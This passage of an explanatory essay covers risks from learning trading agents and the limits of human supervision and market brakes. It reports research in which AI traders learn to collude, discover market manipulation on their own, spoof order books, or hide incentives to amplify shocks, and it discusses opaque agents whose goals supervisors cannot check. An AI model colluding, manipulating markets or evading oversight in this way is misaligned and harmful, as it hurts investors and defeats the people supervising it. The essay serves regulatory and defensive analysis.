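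Both speculators thus drift towards small orders, and each profits from the other's mistake. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy. When few investors ignored news, the bias also caused collusion at every noise level.

| | Price-trigger strategy | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More noise trading | Weakens collusion | Strengthens collusion |
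| More informed traders | Weakens collusion | Weakens collusion |
| Agents care more about future profits | Strengthens collusion | Little effect |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

The last row comes from an earlier version of the paper. In that version, Dou and colleagues also found that agents with a higher learning rate, which forget faster, earned more from the bias. A regulator would need to know which mechanism is operating, because making prices harder to read would disrupt punishment but could make the bias worse.

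### Learning market makers

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied Q-learning programs that act as market makers. The programs quote prices to clients, some of whom know more about the asset than the programs do. They learned to protect themselves against informed clients and to adjust their quotes after each trade, as economic theory predicts, but they charged more than the competitive price. The mark-up shrank when more market makers competed and, surprisingly, when clients were better informed.

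Dou and colleagues point out that these market makers are "stateless", meaning they do not base their decisions on past prices. They therefore cannot punish a rival for undercutting them, so the mark-up has to come from how they learn. This setting resembles the FMSB's hypothetical case of two bond market makers with reinforcement-learning agents.

### Agents that plan ahead

In the speculators' market, every asset expires after one round, so nobody can buy now to sell at a higher price later. Newer research by Goldstein and Dou concerns agents that look ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

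Economists have known for decades that such investors are exploitable. In 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that rational speculators may buy ahead of trend followers and so push prices away from value. An invented example shows how:

1. Two speculators together buy 1,000 shares, which moves the price from $100.00 to $100.10. They pay $100.05 on average.
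2. Trend followers notice the rise and buy, which moves the price to $100.16.
3. The speculators sell their 1,000 shares, and the price falls to $100.06. They receive $100.11 on average and make $60.

Without the trend followers, the speculators would have bought and sold at the same average price and lost the spread. The scheme works only if trend followers react strongly enough to cover trading costs, and if value investors don't sell into the rise. The speculators must also give up any immediate gain for a later one. Each is tempted to sell first, while the price is still $100.16, so coordination matters. The trend followers have now paid about $100.13 for shares priced at $100.06. If they sell in response to the drop, the price falls further, even though nothing about the company has changed.

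A program can discover this kind of scheme by itself. In a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, a program that evolved its strategy by trial and error found that market manipulation was the most profitable strategy, although Mizuta had not intended this. The program's trades moved the simulated price, so it could learn how its own orders affected the market. Agents can learn the same thing in any simulator with realistic price impact, which firms need to train them properly.

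### Spoofing

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman simulated a market to see whom spoofers deceive with the orders they plan to cancel. Some of their traders were zero-intelligence agents who ignored the order book. Others, called heuristic belief learners, used recent orders to estimate which prices would be accepted. In simplified form, such a buyer estimates the chance that a bid at price P will succeed as

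A / (A + R)

where A counts the successful bids and the sell offers at P or lower, and R counts the failed bids at P or higher.

Suppose A and R are both 20 for a bid of $99.98, so the buyer estimates a 50% chance of success. A spoofer places an order to buy 200 shares at $99.99, just behind the best bid of $100.00, and nobody sells to it. The buyer counts 200 more failed bids and lowers its estimate to 20/240, or 8%, so it bids higher. Sellers see more demand and raise their asking prices. The price rises, and the spoofer sells shares it bought earlier and then cancels the 200-share order.

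The zero-intelligence agents were immune to spoofing because they ignored the order book. But when nobody was spoofing, the belief learners' use of the order book improved price discovery and increased the total gains from trade. Spoofing pushed prices away from value and made learning from the order book less rewarding, so fewer traders used this strategy once everyone had adapted. Usually, enough traders still used it for spoofing to remain possible.

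Wang, Wellman and their colleagues later tried several defences:

- **Hiding the best prices.** The exchange concealed a few price levels nearest the middle of the book, so a spoofer could not tell where to place an order safely behind the best bid. Honest traders also lost information, so this helped only under some conditions. Spoofers who placed test orders to uncover the hidden prices spent and risked more than they gained.
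- **Ignoring suspicious orders.** Traders disregarded orders at the price levels where spoofers were likely to place them. They became harder to deceive and did about as well as before in honest markets.
- **Correcting for bias.** Traders used the whole book but adjusted their final price to allow for errors in their estimates. This improved their results with and without spoofing.

The two changes to trading strategy look more promising than concealment because each trader can adopt them without a new exchange rule. But the simulated spoofer used a fixed strategy, and a spoofer that learned could move its orders to whichever price levels traders still relied on. Real spoofers already vary their methods, and Navinder Sarao kept his orders well away from the best price.

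### Order books filled with learning traders

*Agentic Limit Order Books* (Rosenzweig, 2026) simulates an exchange where learning agents provide all the offers. The exchange has three kinds of participant. Liquidity providers learn to place limit orders for profit and can see a set number of ticks on either side of the best prices. Scalpers are similar but see only two price levels on each side. A single non-learning trader sends random market orders for up to 50 units.

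Rosenzweig varied the number of liquidity providers and how far into the book they could see, and ran each combination 10,000 times. The market changed abruptly between three states:

| State | When it occurs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Too few liquidity providers | One side of the book runs out of orders in over 90% of runs |
| Continuous | Enough providers, who can see far enough | The market works and prices move |
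| Frozen | Too many providers for the depth they can see | Prices barely move |

The number of providers needed to prevent a collapse did not depend on how far they could see, but the distance they needed to see to avoid a freeze grew in proportion to the number of providers. When they could see ten ticks, for example, the market froze with 14 providers and froze much more severely with 29, as volatility fell from 0.43 ticks to 0.005.

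He then added a single purchase of 200 units, four times the largest random order, and compared the average price with the average in runs without the purchase. In a working market, the effect of the purchase faded if volatility beforehand was below about 4.21 ticks. Near that value the effect was permanent, and above it the purchase set off a cascade that kept going. In a frozen market, the purchase dislodged the price in only a few runs when volatility was below 0.1 ticks, but in most runs when volatility was higher.

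The figure of 4.21 ticks applies only to this simulation, not to real shares. Rosenzweig notes that identical agents are clearly unrealistic. He attributes the behaviour to feedback between learning agents, which rule-based models lack, but he did not test rule-based traders in the same market. Market makers with fixed rules and inventory limits might well produce similar states, since the simulated flash crash required no learning.

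In the paper's model, the market can be stable only if the random trader buys and sells equally often on average. If its orders are unbalanced enough, they eventually fill every provider's inventory, and the market collapses however many providers there are. Orders were unbalanced in May 2010, so a market that looks safe in this model could still fail in the same way.

### How far the results apply to real markets

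Critics disagree about whether the speculators' behaviour counts as collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out any agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, as profits above the competitive level that each trader could give up for a quick gain at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning bias might not count as collusion under Calvano's stricter usage. Brown has a point about the word, but investors who pay more are just as badly off without an agreement. The definition matters more in law, because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers think such work can help regulators find gaps in existing rules.

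Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second during normal trading hours, that would take 3 to 8,500 years. At a thousand rounds a second, it would take between less than a day and about eight years, although the market would have to stay the same throughout. Dou and colleagues reply that firms already train trading programs in simulators before using them. That answers the objection about time, but the study's two speculators trained together, whereas real competitors train separately. In 2022, Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found that collusion between product-pricing programs consistently broke down when the programs were paired with partners they had not trained with. It became more robust when the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could use, which suggests that collusion would hold up better among firms with similar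 software. Collusion that comes from the learning bias may also survive better than collusion that relies on punishment, because it does not depend on having learned how a particular rival behaves.

The main experiments had only two informed traders, and collusion weakened as their number grew. Some real markets are almost as concentrated. On the London Stock Exchange, for example, six firms won 82% of the races. Larger groups of people have also managed to keep prices high. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted 70 of 100 heavily traded shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents (2024)* also criticises earlier models for relying on designated dealers to set prices, since almost anyone can provide liquidity in modern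 markets.

The agents were also very simple, with 15 possible orders and a memory of one round. More memory made the price-trigger strategy more profitable, so simplicity does not account for that result. Better learning could still undermine the bias. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of work on product pricing, describes it as plausible that more thorough exploration destabilises collusion. Dou and colleagues argue that no speculator would want a better algorithm, because rivals would copy it and everyone's profits would shrink. This is their least convincing reply, because trading firms keep buying faster equipment despite facing the same prospect.

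Hiding information from agents may not reliably prevent collusion either. In a simulation of Q-learners that set product prices, *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) found that restricting the learners' information could strengthen collusion. Dou and colleagues, however, found that removing past prices weakened collusion in a market with little noise.

The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in German areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. No comparable study has found trading programs colluding, and collusion would be hard to detect because a cautious order looks the same whether the trader is colluding, biased or careful. Dou and colleagues fairly describe their work as qualitative and a proof of concept. It shows that independent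 learners can reach a collusive outcome, but readers can infer little about any real market from the 10% figure.

### Jonathan Hall's speeches

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has taken these results more seriously than most officials. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes two hypothetical future trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" trades on what an asset is worth, which makes markets more efficient in good times, but it may fail when conditions change. "Flo" tries to predict what other traders will do. Hall cites Dou and colleagues as evidence that programs like Flo could learn to collude simply because collusion is profitable.

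Hall was more worried that Flo might learn to profit from instability. A program that makes its largest gains during a crisis has an incentive to make a shock worse, and that behavior might stay hidden until a shock arrives. Hall stressed that this was a thought experiment, not a description of anything he saw in the market. The research on planning agents now gives the idea some theoretical support, though manipulating trend followers is very different from deliberately deepening a crisis.

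Hall told British MPs in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In his 11 November 2026 speech, *Principals and Agents*, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

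In 2024 he proposed that firms train such programs to follow the regulator's rulebook, much as the AI company Anthropic trains language models on a written set of principles, and repeat the training so that the programs do not forget it. He also wanted firms to test programs alongside other learning agents and search for hidden incentives to amplify shocks, and he wanted managers to be responsible for whatever their programs do. His hardest proposed test checks whether a program values following the rules or only avoids getting caught. The simulated speculators would pass any check for forbidden messages because they never send any.

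## Why human supervision falls behind

Jonathan Hall wants managers to answer for whatever their trading programs do. But a manager has to notice that something is wrong before stopping a program, and a fast program goes on trading in the meantime. Supervision is a chain of four steps: detecting a problem, diagnosing its cause, deciding what to do and acting. If the program loses money at a steady rate L, the damage is roughly

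damage = L × (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the four steps take five minutes in total. A program that loses $1,000 a second would lose $300,000 before its supervisors stopped it. A program that trades and loses money a hundred times as fast would lose $30 million. Faster machines raise L but don't shorten the time people need for these steps.

### Knight Capital

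On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation cost the American broker Knight Capital over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares at the time. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. A technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with this setting activated it on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a parent order was complete.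 But Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it now kept sending child orders indefinitely.

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of these companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the share price moved by over 10%.

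Knight's $460 million loss, spread over 45 minutes, averages about $170,000 a second, or $10 million a minute. The total also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

Knight could have caught the fault before it lost any money. Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

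Senior staff at Knight noticed the problem fairly quickly because they saw large positions building up when the market opened, but diagnosing it took much longer. The positions were in an account that also held trades from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. Knight's main monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not display the limits traders were supposed to observe, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

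Engineers looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. If the router spread orders evenly, this could have multiplied the faulty trading by up to eight. The formula then needs a separate loss rate for the time before and after the repair:

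damage = L₁t₁ + L₂t₂

In a hypothetical case, a faulty trading program loses $50,000 a second for 20 minutes, and then engineers make a mistaken repair that doubles the rate of loss for another 20 minutes. The firm loses $60 million before the repair and $120 million after it, for a total of $180 million. It would have lost $120 million if the engineers had left the program alone for the whole 40 minutes.

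Knight could have stopped the losses without diagnosing the fault by disconnecting the router. If it had done so two minutes after the open, it would have lost about $20 million, assuming losses at the average rate. But the router carried at least 1% of American share trading, so disconnecting it would have left customers' orders unfilled, and Knight's engineers had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

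### Citigroup's mistaken order

A person started the Citigroup error of 2 May 2022, and automatic controls stopped most of it. Two British regulators published their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA supervises conduct in financial markets, and the PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then checked only one figure on the screen. A data feed was down, and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign.

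A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window that showed the remaining total of $196 billion.

| What happened to the order | Number of share orders | Value |
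|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Selling began at 08:56:40. At 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded a different trade correctly, the trader noticed a large negative position that was growing quickly. It took several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30. The episode lasted 13 minutes and 50 seconds and cost Citigroup $48 million, or about $58,000 a second.

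At that average rate, about $36 million of Citigroup's loss came in the ten minutes or so before its trader noticed, and about $12 million came during the other three steps. The trader, who had entered the order personally, understood the cause soon after seeing the position. Knight's staff, by contrast, saw the positions early but could not explain them.

The monitoring staff did worse. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. That desk passed on none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When European share prices dropped, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the reason, without suspecting their own firm. A separate team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the remaining eight at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

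An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, before the trader had noticed anything. The regulators say that the fall coincided with the order, but not that the order caused it.

Citigroup's loss could easily have been much larger. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader cancelled the order. A faster algorithm would have left the trader far less time to cancel. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

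### Approving, watching and setting limits

A firm can have a person approve each trade, have someone watch the program with the power to intervene, or set limits in advance that a machine enforces. Most firms combine these methods, but each stops working at a different trading speed.

| Agent's pace | Approving each trade | Watching and intervening | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few decisions a day | Practical | Practical | Practical |
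| A decision every second or so | Only for a few large orders | Practical if losses build up over minutes | Practical |
| Thousands of orders a second | Impossible | Too late to prevent the first losses | Practical |

Human approval of each action is the first form of supervision to fail. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, approving every trade in real time would have required about 44,000 people. Breeden has called human approval of every action unrealistic.

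Requiring human approval only for large parent orders would not have helped at Knight, because all 212 parent orders were genuine and the router mishandled them. At Citigroup, a person approved the order even though the screen showed its enormous value. People who dismiss dozens of routine warnings a day learn to click through them, so approval can fail even when there is plenty of time to review an order.

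Human supervision works only if people can notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the trading in the time available. That time is the largest loss the firm can accept divided by the rate of loss. A firm willing to lose $10 million would have had 59 seconds at Knight's rate and just under three minutes at Citigroup's. In the flash crash of 2010, fast traders passed 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds, too quickly for anyone to find out why. Human supervision is much better suited to faults that build up over hours, such as a program that accumulates too much of one stock.

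Limits can keep up with any agent because people set them in advance. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second ($6.65 billion over 2,700 seconds), so a working limit would have blocked further orders after about a second, when Knight's loss was still negligible.

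Limits work only if people set them well and keep them up to date. Citigroup's system suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for over two years. The London desk also had no hard limit on the total value of a basket of shares. The New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and according to the FCA, the same control in London would have stopped the entire order.

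Firms also tend to guard against repeats of their last accident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It corrected that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Some harmful behaviour would not breach a limit on size or losses. The Q-learning speculators that learned to collude did so by placing smaller orders and earning steadier profits, which would look prudent on most risk reports.

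### When people cannot interpret the agent

Knight's engineers could in principle have found the fault by reading the code. A learned strategy has no line of code that explains why the agent sold, so diagnosis may take much longer or fail. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that this problem is more fundamental than speed. The Princeton economist presented the paper to central bankers in August at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming.

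Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side knows a fact that the other does not. The seller of a used car may know that its gearbox is failing, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can hire a mechanic. In Brunnermeier's "asymmetric understanding", asking or inspecting would not help, because the agent decides in ways that do not translate into human concepts. But the agent has learned from human text or behaviour and can predict people fairly well.

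Brunnermeier bases this argument on two problems from computer science. Engineers can record everything that happens inside a neural network, but often cannot reliably work out from the record what caused a decision. It is also hard to give an agent exactly the goals its owner intends. Without a way to interpret the agent, nobody can tell from outside that it is pursuing the wrong goal. He thinks such mistaken goals arise most naturally in programs that maximise an explicit reward, like a Q-learning trader, and less so in language-model agents.

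In the slides for his talk, Brunnermeier applies this to prices. Investors can infer the information behind a price only if they know how other traders respond to information. In the earlier example, two speculators hold back like a cartel, and an asset worth 2 trades at 1.50. Competing traders would close two-thirds of the gap between 1 and the true value, so an outsider who sees 1.50 and assumes competition will conclude that the asset is worth 1.75. Brunnermeier expects prices to become more erratic as a result, and arbitrage to stabilise them less.

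Brunnermeier calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion" and proposes dividing the market so that one part does not depend on AI. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible* describes this part as a separate, slow venue where only people could trade, and which might see little business in normal times. In a crisis, regulators would open the boundary between the two parts, and essential trading would move to the human venue. Regular use of the venue would also keep people skilled enough to take over. Brunnermeier accepts that markets would be less efficient in normal times in exchange for the ability to stop a cascade.

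People can sometimes work out what a learning agent is doing, as Dou and colleagues did with their colluding speculators. But those researchers could rerun their simulated market with one change at a time, which a supervisor cannot do with a live exchange.

The economist Raghuram Rajan questioned the paper at the same meeting. His *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"* asks whether the contest is really between people and AI, since people with AI tools may face other people with AI tools. He also doubts that human traders are any easier to interpret or to align with their employers' interests. Banks already deal with people they cannot fully understand by requiring capital and collateral, making traders share in losses, and limiting how much anyone can borrow. These safeguards work without an explanation of each decision, which is a strong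 reply to the claim that opaque agents leave supervisors helpless. They are less useful if an agent can find a gap in them faster than anyone can close it.

Rajan adds that researchers may learn to interpret AI models better, and that AI traders might stay calm and keep buying when people panic. He thinks correlated behaviour may be the greatest danger, but suggests that differences between models reduce it. To illustrate, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" and got three different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, because a request for elegant verse encourages varied answers, and Ross and colleagues found much more agreement when different models traded.

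The human venue has practical problems too. If it normally handled 1% of trading and a tenth of all trading moved there in a crisis, its few market makers would face ten times their usual business. Regulators would also have to stop traders on the venue from simply following an AI system's advice. Human trading can also go wrong, as it did when a person typed Citigroup's $444 billion order. The proposal makes most sense as a way to keep a small amount of essential trading going during an outage of AI systems, and much less sense as a place for everyone who wants to sell.

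Brunnermeier describes the policy ideas as speculative and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. His paper deliberately concentrates on extreme scenarios and contains few equations, so it does not estimate how likely those scenarios are. Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters, reported that participants found the paper a useful way to frame the question, but that central bankers there were more concerned with near-term matters. Rajan concluded that policy changes need more experience and debate.

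### What the Bank of England's AI Consortium has said

Practitioners have raised similar worries in the AI Consortium, a group from banks, technology companies and universities that the Bank of England runs with the FCA. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October record members' concern that automated, interconnected decisions could rapidly amplify shocks. The minutes reflect the members' own views, not Bank policy.

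The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (February 2026) record that AI, and agents in particular, "may compress decision-making latency" in ways that challenge the usual methods of escalation and oversight. If a firm needs ten minutes to pass a problem up to a senior manager, its agents may have made hundreds more decisions by then. Consortium members also thought that keeping a "human in the loop" would become harder as firms move agents from office work into markets.

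Some members doubted that any of this was new compared with ordinary algorithmic trading. Knight's losses in 2012 support them, since a rule-based program with no AI caused them. Others replied that AI adds scale and can respond differently to the same input, which makes a fault harder to reproduce and therefore to diagnose. One member saw an advantage in language models because people can read their reasoning and follow how a decision developed. This could shorten an investigation, although Brunnermeier's point about unreliable explanations applies here too.

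By the June meeting, the discussion had moved towards alternatives to human supervision. According to the Bank of England's minutes, members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more war games, in which firms rehearse how their systems would respond to unexpected events. One working group wanted firms to keep agents within clearly defined limits. Another proposed that firms work out in advance what types of failure could occur, which signals would reveal them, how little evidence would be enough to diagnose them, and which controls would then contain the damage. Knight's engineers had no such plan and had to work this out while the router was still trading.

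The June minutes also describe a problem that no firm's supervisors can solve alone. An outage at a shared AI provider could cause problems across firms within minutes, while similar errors at many firms might build up so gradually that each firm's results look normal. Only someone who can compare the firms would notice the pattern. Citigroup's monitoring desk had a similar difficulty on a smaller scale in 2022, when its staff saw the whole European market falling but did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own system.

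## Automatic brakes: trading halts, price limits and kill switches

An automatic brake blocks an order or stops trading without waiting for anyone to find out what went wrong. A sell order first has to pass checks inside the trader's firm. The exchange then applies its price limits. In a severe crash, the exchanges stop the whole market.

### Checks inside the firm

American brokers must follow Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject likely mistakes, such as duplicates or orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule contains no figures, so each broker decides what counts as unreasonable.

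The European Commission's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, is more specific. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle, which switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's router averaged almost 19,000 trades per customer order. A throttle set at 1,000 trades per order would have cut the total from 4 million trades to 212,000 at most.

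RTS 6 also requires a firm's monitoring system to produce alerts within five seconds. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds, a small part of its total loss. But an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, which Citigroup's monitoring desk failed to do.

Firms often set these controls badly. *Market Access Rule*, guidance on Rule 15c3-5 from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, describes brokers that chose unreasonable limits, exempted certain types of order from price checks, or had no reliable way to restore a limit after raising it temporarily. Others relied on a vendor's tool without understanding how it worked.

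### A falling share and its price bands

American exchanges limit how far a stock's price can move within a few minutes. The SEC approved the system, called Limit Up/Limit Down, as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. According to the plan's official description, a stock may not trade outside a band around its average trade price over the previous five minutes. For stocks that closed above $3 the day before, the band extends 5% either side of that average for large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. The bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

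The reference price changes only if the new average is at least 1% away from the old one, and each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. The table follows an invented large-company share that starts to fall at 11:00.

| Time | Event | Reference price | Lower band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Selling begins at $40.00 | $40.00 | $38.00 |
| 11:03:00 | Share trades at $38.90, but the five-minute average is still $39.70 | $40.00 | $38.00 |
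| 11:03:20 | Average reaches $39.60, exactly 1% lower | $39.60 | $37.62 |
| 11:04:00 | Best offer drops to $37.62 and a "limit state" begins | $39.60 | $37.62 |
| 11:04:15 | Sellers are still waiting at $37.62, so trading pauses | – | – |
| 11:09:15 | An auction reopens trading at $36.00 | $36.00 | $34.20 |

During the limit state, the share can still trade at $37.62 but not below it. Trading would have continued without a pause if, within 15 seconds, buyers had bought every share offered at that price or the sellers had cancelled their orders. The exchange that lists the share can extend the five-minute pause by another five minutes. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains that this exchange then reopens trading with an auction.

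Because the bands follow the average, they stop sudden falls but not gradual ones. If a share falls steadily by *r* percent a minute, its average price over the past five minutes is about 2.5*r* percent above the current price, so it reaches a 5% band only if it falls by nearly 2% a minute for several minutes. A share that lost 5% evenly over five minutes, about as much as the E-mini lost in 2010, would not trigger a pause. Most very small, very fast crashes would not trigger one either, since a price can drop by 1% in 25 milliseconds and stay well inside the band.

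The bands are much better at preventing absurd prices. For most shares, today's bands would make it almost impossible to trade 60% away from the price of a few minutes earlier, as happened in May 2010. They also give people time to react. A trading program could push a share to its lower band in milliseconds, but people then have 15 seconds to notice and at least five minutes to look for the cause.

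### Halting the whole market

A market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the thresholds, shown here with the other American limits.

| Brake | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, large companies above $3 | 5% from the five-minute average | No trades outside the band |
| Price band, most smaller companies above $3 | 10% from the five-minute average | No trades outside the band |
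| Single-share pause | 15 seconds in a limit state | 5 minutes, can be extended |
| Market-wide, Level 1 | Index down 7% before 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, Level 2 | Index down 13% before 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, Level 3 | Index down 20% at any time | Market closed for the rest of the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 can each be triggered only once a day. If the index falls 7% and then falls further after trading resumes, there is no new halt until the loss reaches 13%. Options on shares stop trading too, and the exchange cancels any options trades made after the halt begins. Futures have their own limits. NBC Miami explained during one overnight fall that, outside American trading hours, S&P 500 futures cannot trade more than 7% down, although trading can continue at that limit if somebody is willing to buy.

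On the New York Stock Exchange, traders can still cancel waiting orders during a halt, and the exchange cancels orders that were hidden from other traders. The order book can therefore be thinner at the end of a halt than at the beginning. Specialist market makers usually run the reopening auctions by computer, but they can take over by hand if conditions require it, which gives people a direct role in setting the first price after a crash.

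Exchanges introduced these halts in 1988 in response to the October 1987 crash (Fortune, 2020). On 9 March 2020, a 7% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and three more halts followed that month. The index did not reach the 13% threshold for a second halt on any of the four days, although it closed about 12% down on 16 March. The halts may have helped, but central banks and governments were also taking emergency measures, so the lack of a second halt on those days is not much evidence either way.

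Other countries use gentler brakes. In Hong Kong, when a share's price moves too far within a short time, the exchange starts a five-minute cooling-off period during which trading continues, but only within a fixed price range. The exchange's operator, HKEX, says the mechanism is designed for flash crashes and algorithm errors.

### Kill switches

Unlike a halt, which stops everyone, a kill switch stops one trader. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel all its waiting orders on every exchange immediately, or only those from a particular algorithm, desk or client, so it has to know who or what sent each order. According to guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders. A companion regulation for exchanges, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, requires them to set rules for their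 members' kill switches.

A kill switch cancels open orders but does not undo trades. If Knight had pressed one after 20 minutes, it would still have had to sell billions of dollars of unwanted shares. The switch can also hurt other traders. Suppose ten market makers each bid for 100 contracts at every price step, and four of them use the same faulty software. If all four press their kill switches, a sale of 1,000 contracts moves the price through two steps instead of one. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how to shut a program down without disrupting the market, and ESMA recommends gradual procedures for large systems.

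A kill switch also has to be triggered, and if a person does it, the switch is as slow as the human supervision it was meant to replace. An automatic trigger can act in microseconds, but it can also fire by mistake, and the sudden withdrawal of a large market maker is itself a shock to the market.

### How a pause can stop a crash

The strongest argument for a pause is that sellers in a fast crash arrive sooner than buyers. In the earlier inventory-loop example, sellers had 3,500 contracts to sell while the remaining market makers bid for only 500 at each step, so the price fell by seven steps. If a pause gave other investors time to bid for another 3,000 contracts at the first step, all 3,500 would sell there. The auction after the pause would match these orders at one price, much as a batch auction does.

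A long enough pause can also interrupt the volume loop. After a five-minute pause, the previous minute's volume is zero, so a program that sells a fixed share of that volume, like the one in 2010, would stop selling until the reopening auction created new volume. The pause in 2010 lasted only five seconds and removed little of one minute's trading. The price stopped falling then, but one case is not enough to tell whether buyers came because of the pause or because the price had become attractive.

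A pause brings in buyers only if investors think the price has fallen too far. When bad news has made a share worth less, the pause only delays the fall and prevents people who need to sell from doing so.

### Selling before the gate closes

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, which can make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a mathematical model of a market in which investors disagree about what shares are worth.

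In the model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares. This is safe only while they can sell as losses build up. They cannot sell during a halt, so they want to pay off their debts before it begins. More pessimistic investors then have to hold the shares, which they buy only at a lower price. Everyone can foresee this, so the price drops before the market reaches the halt threshold.

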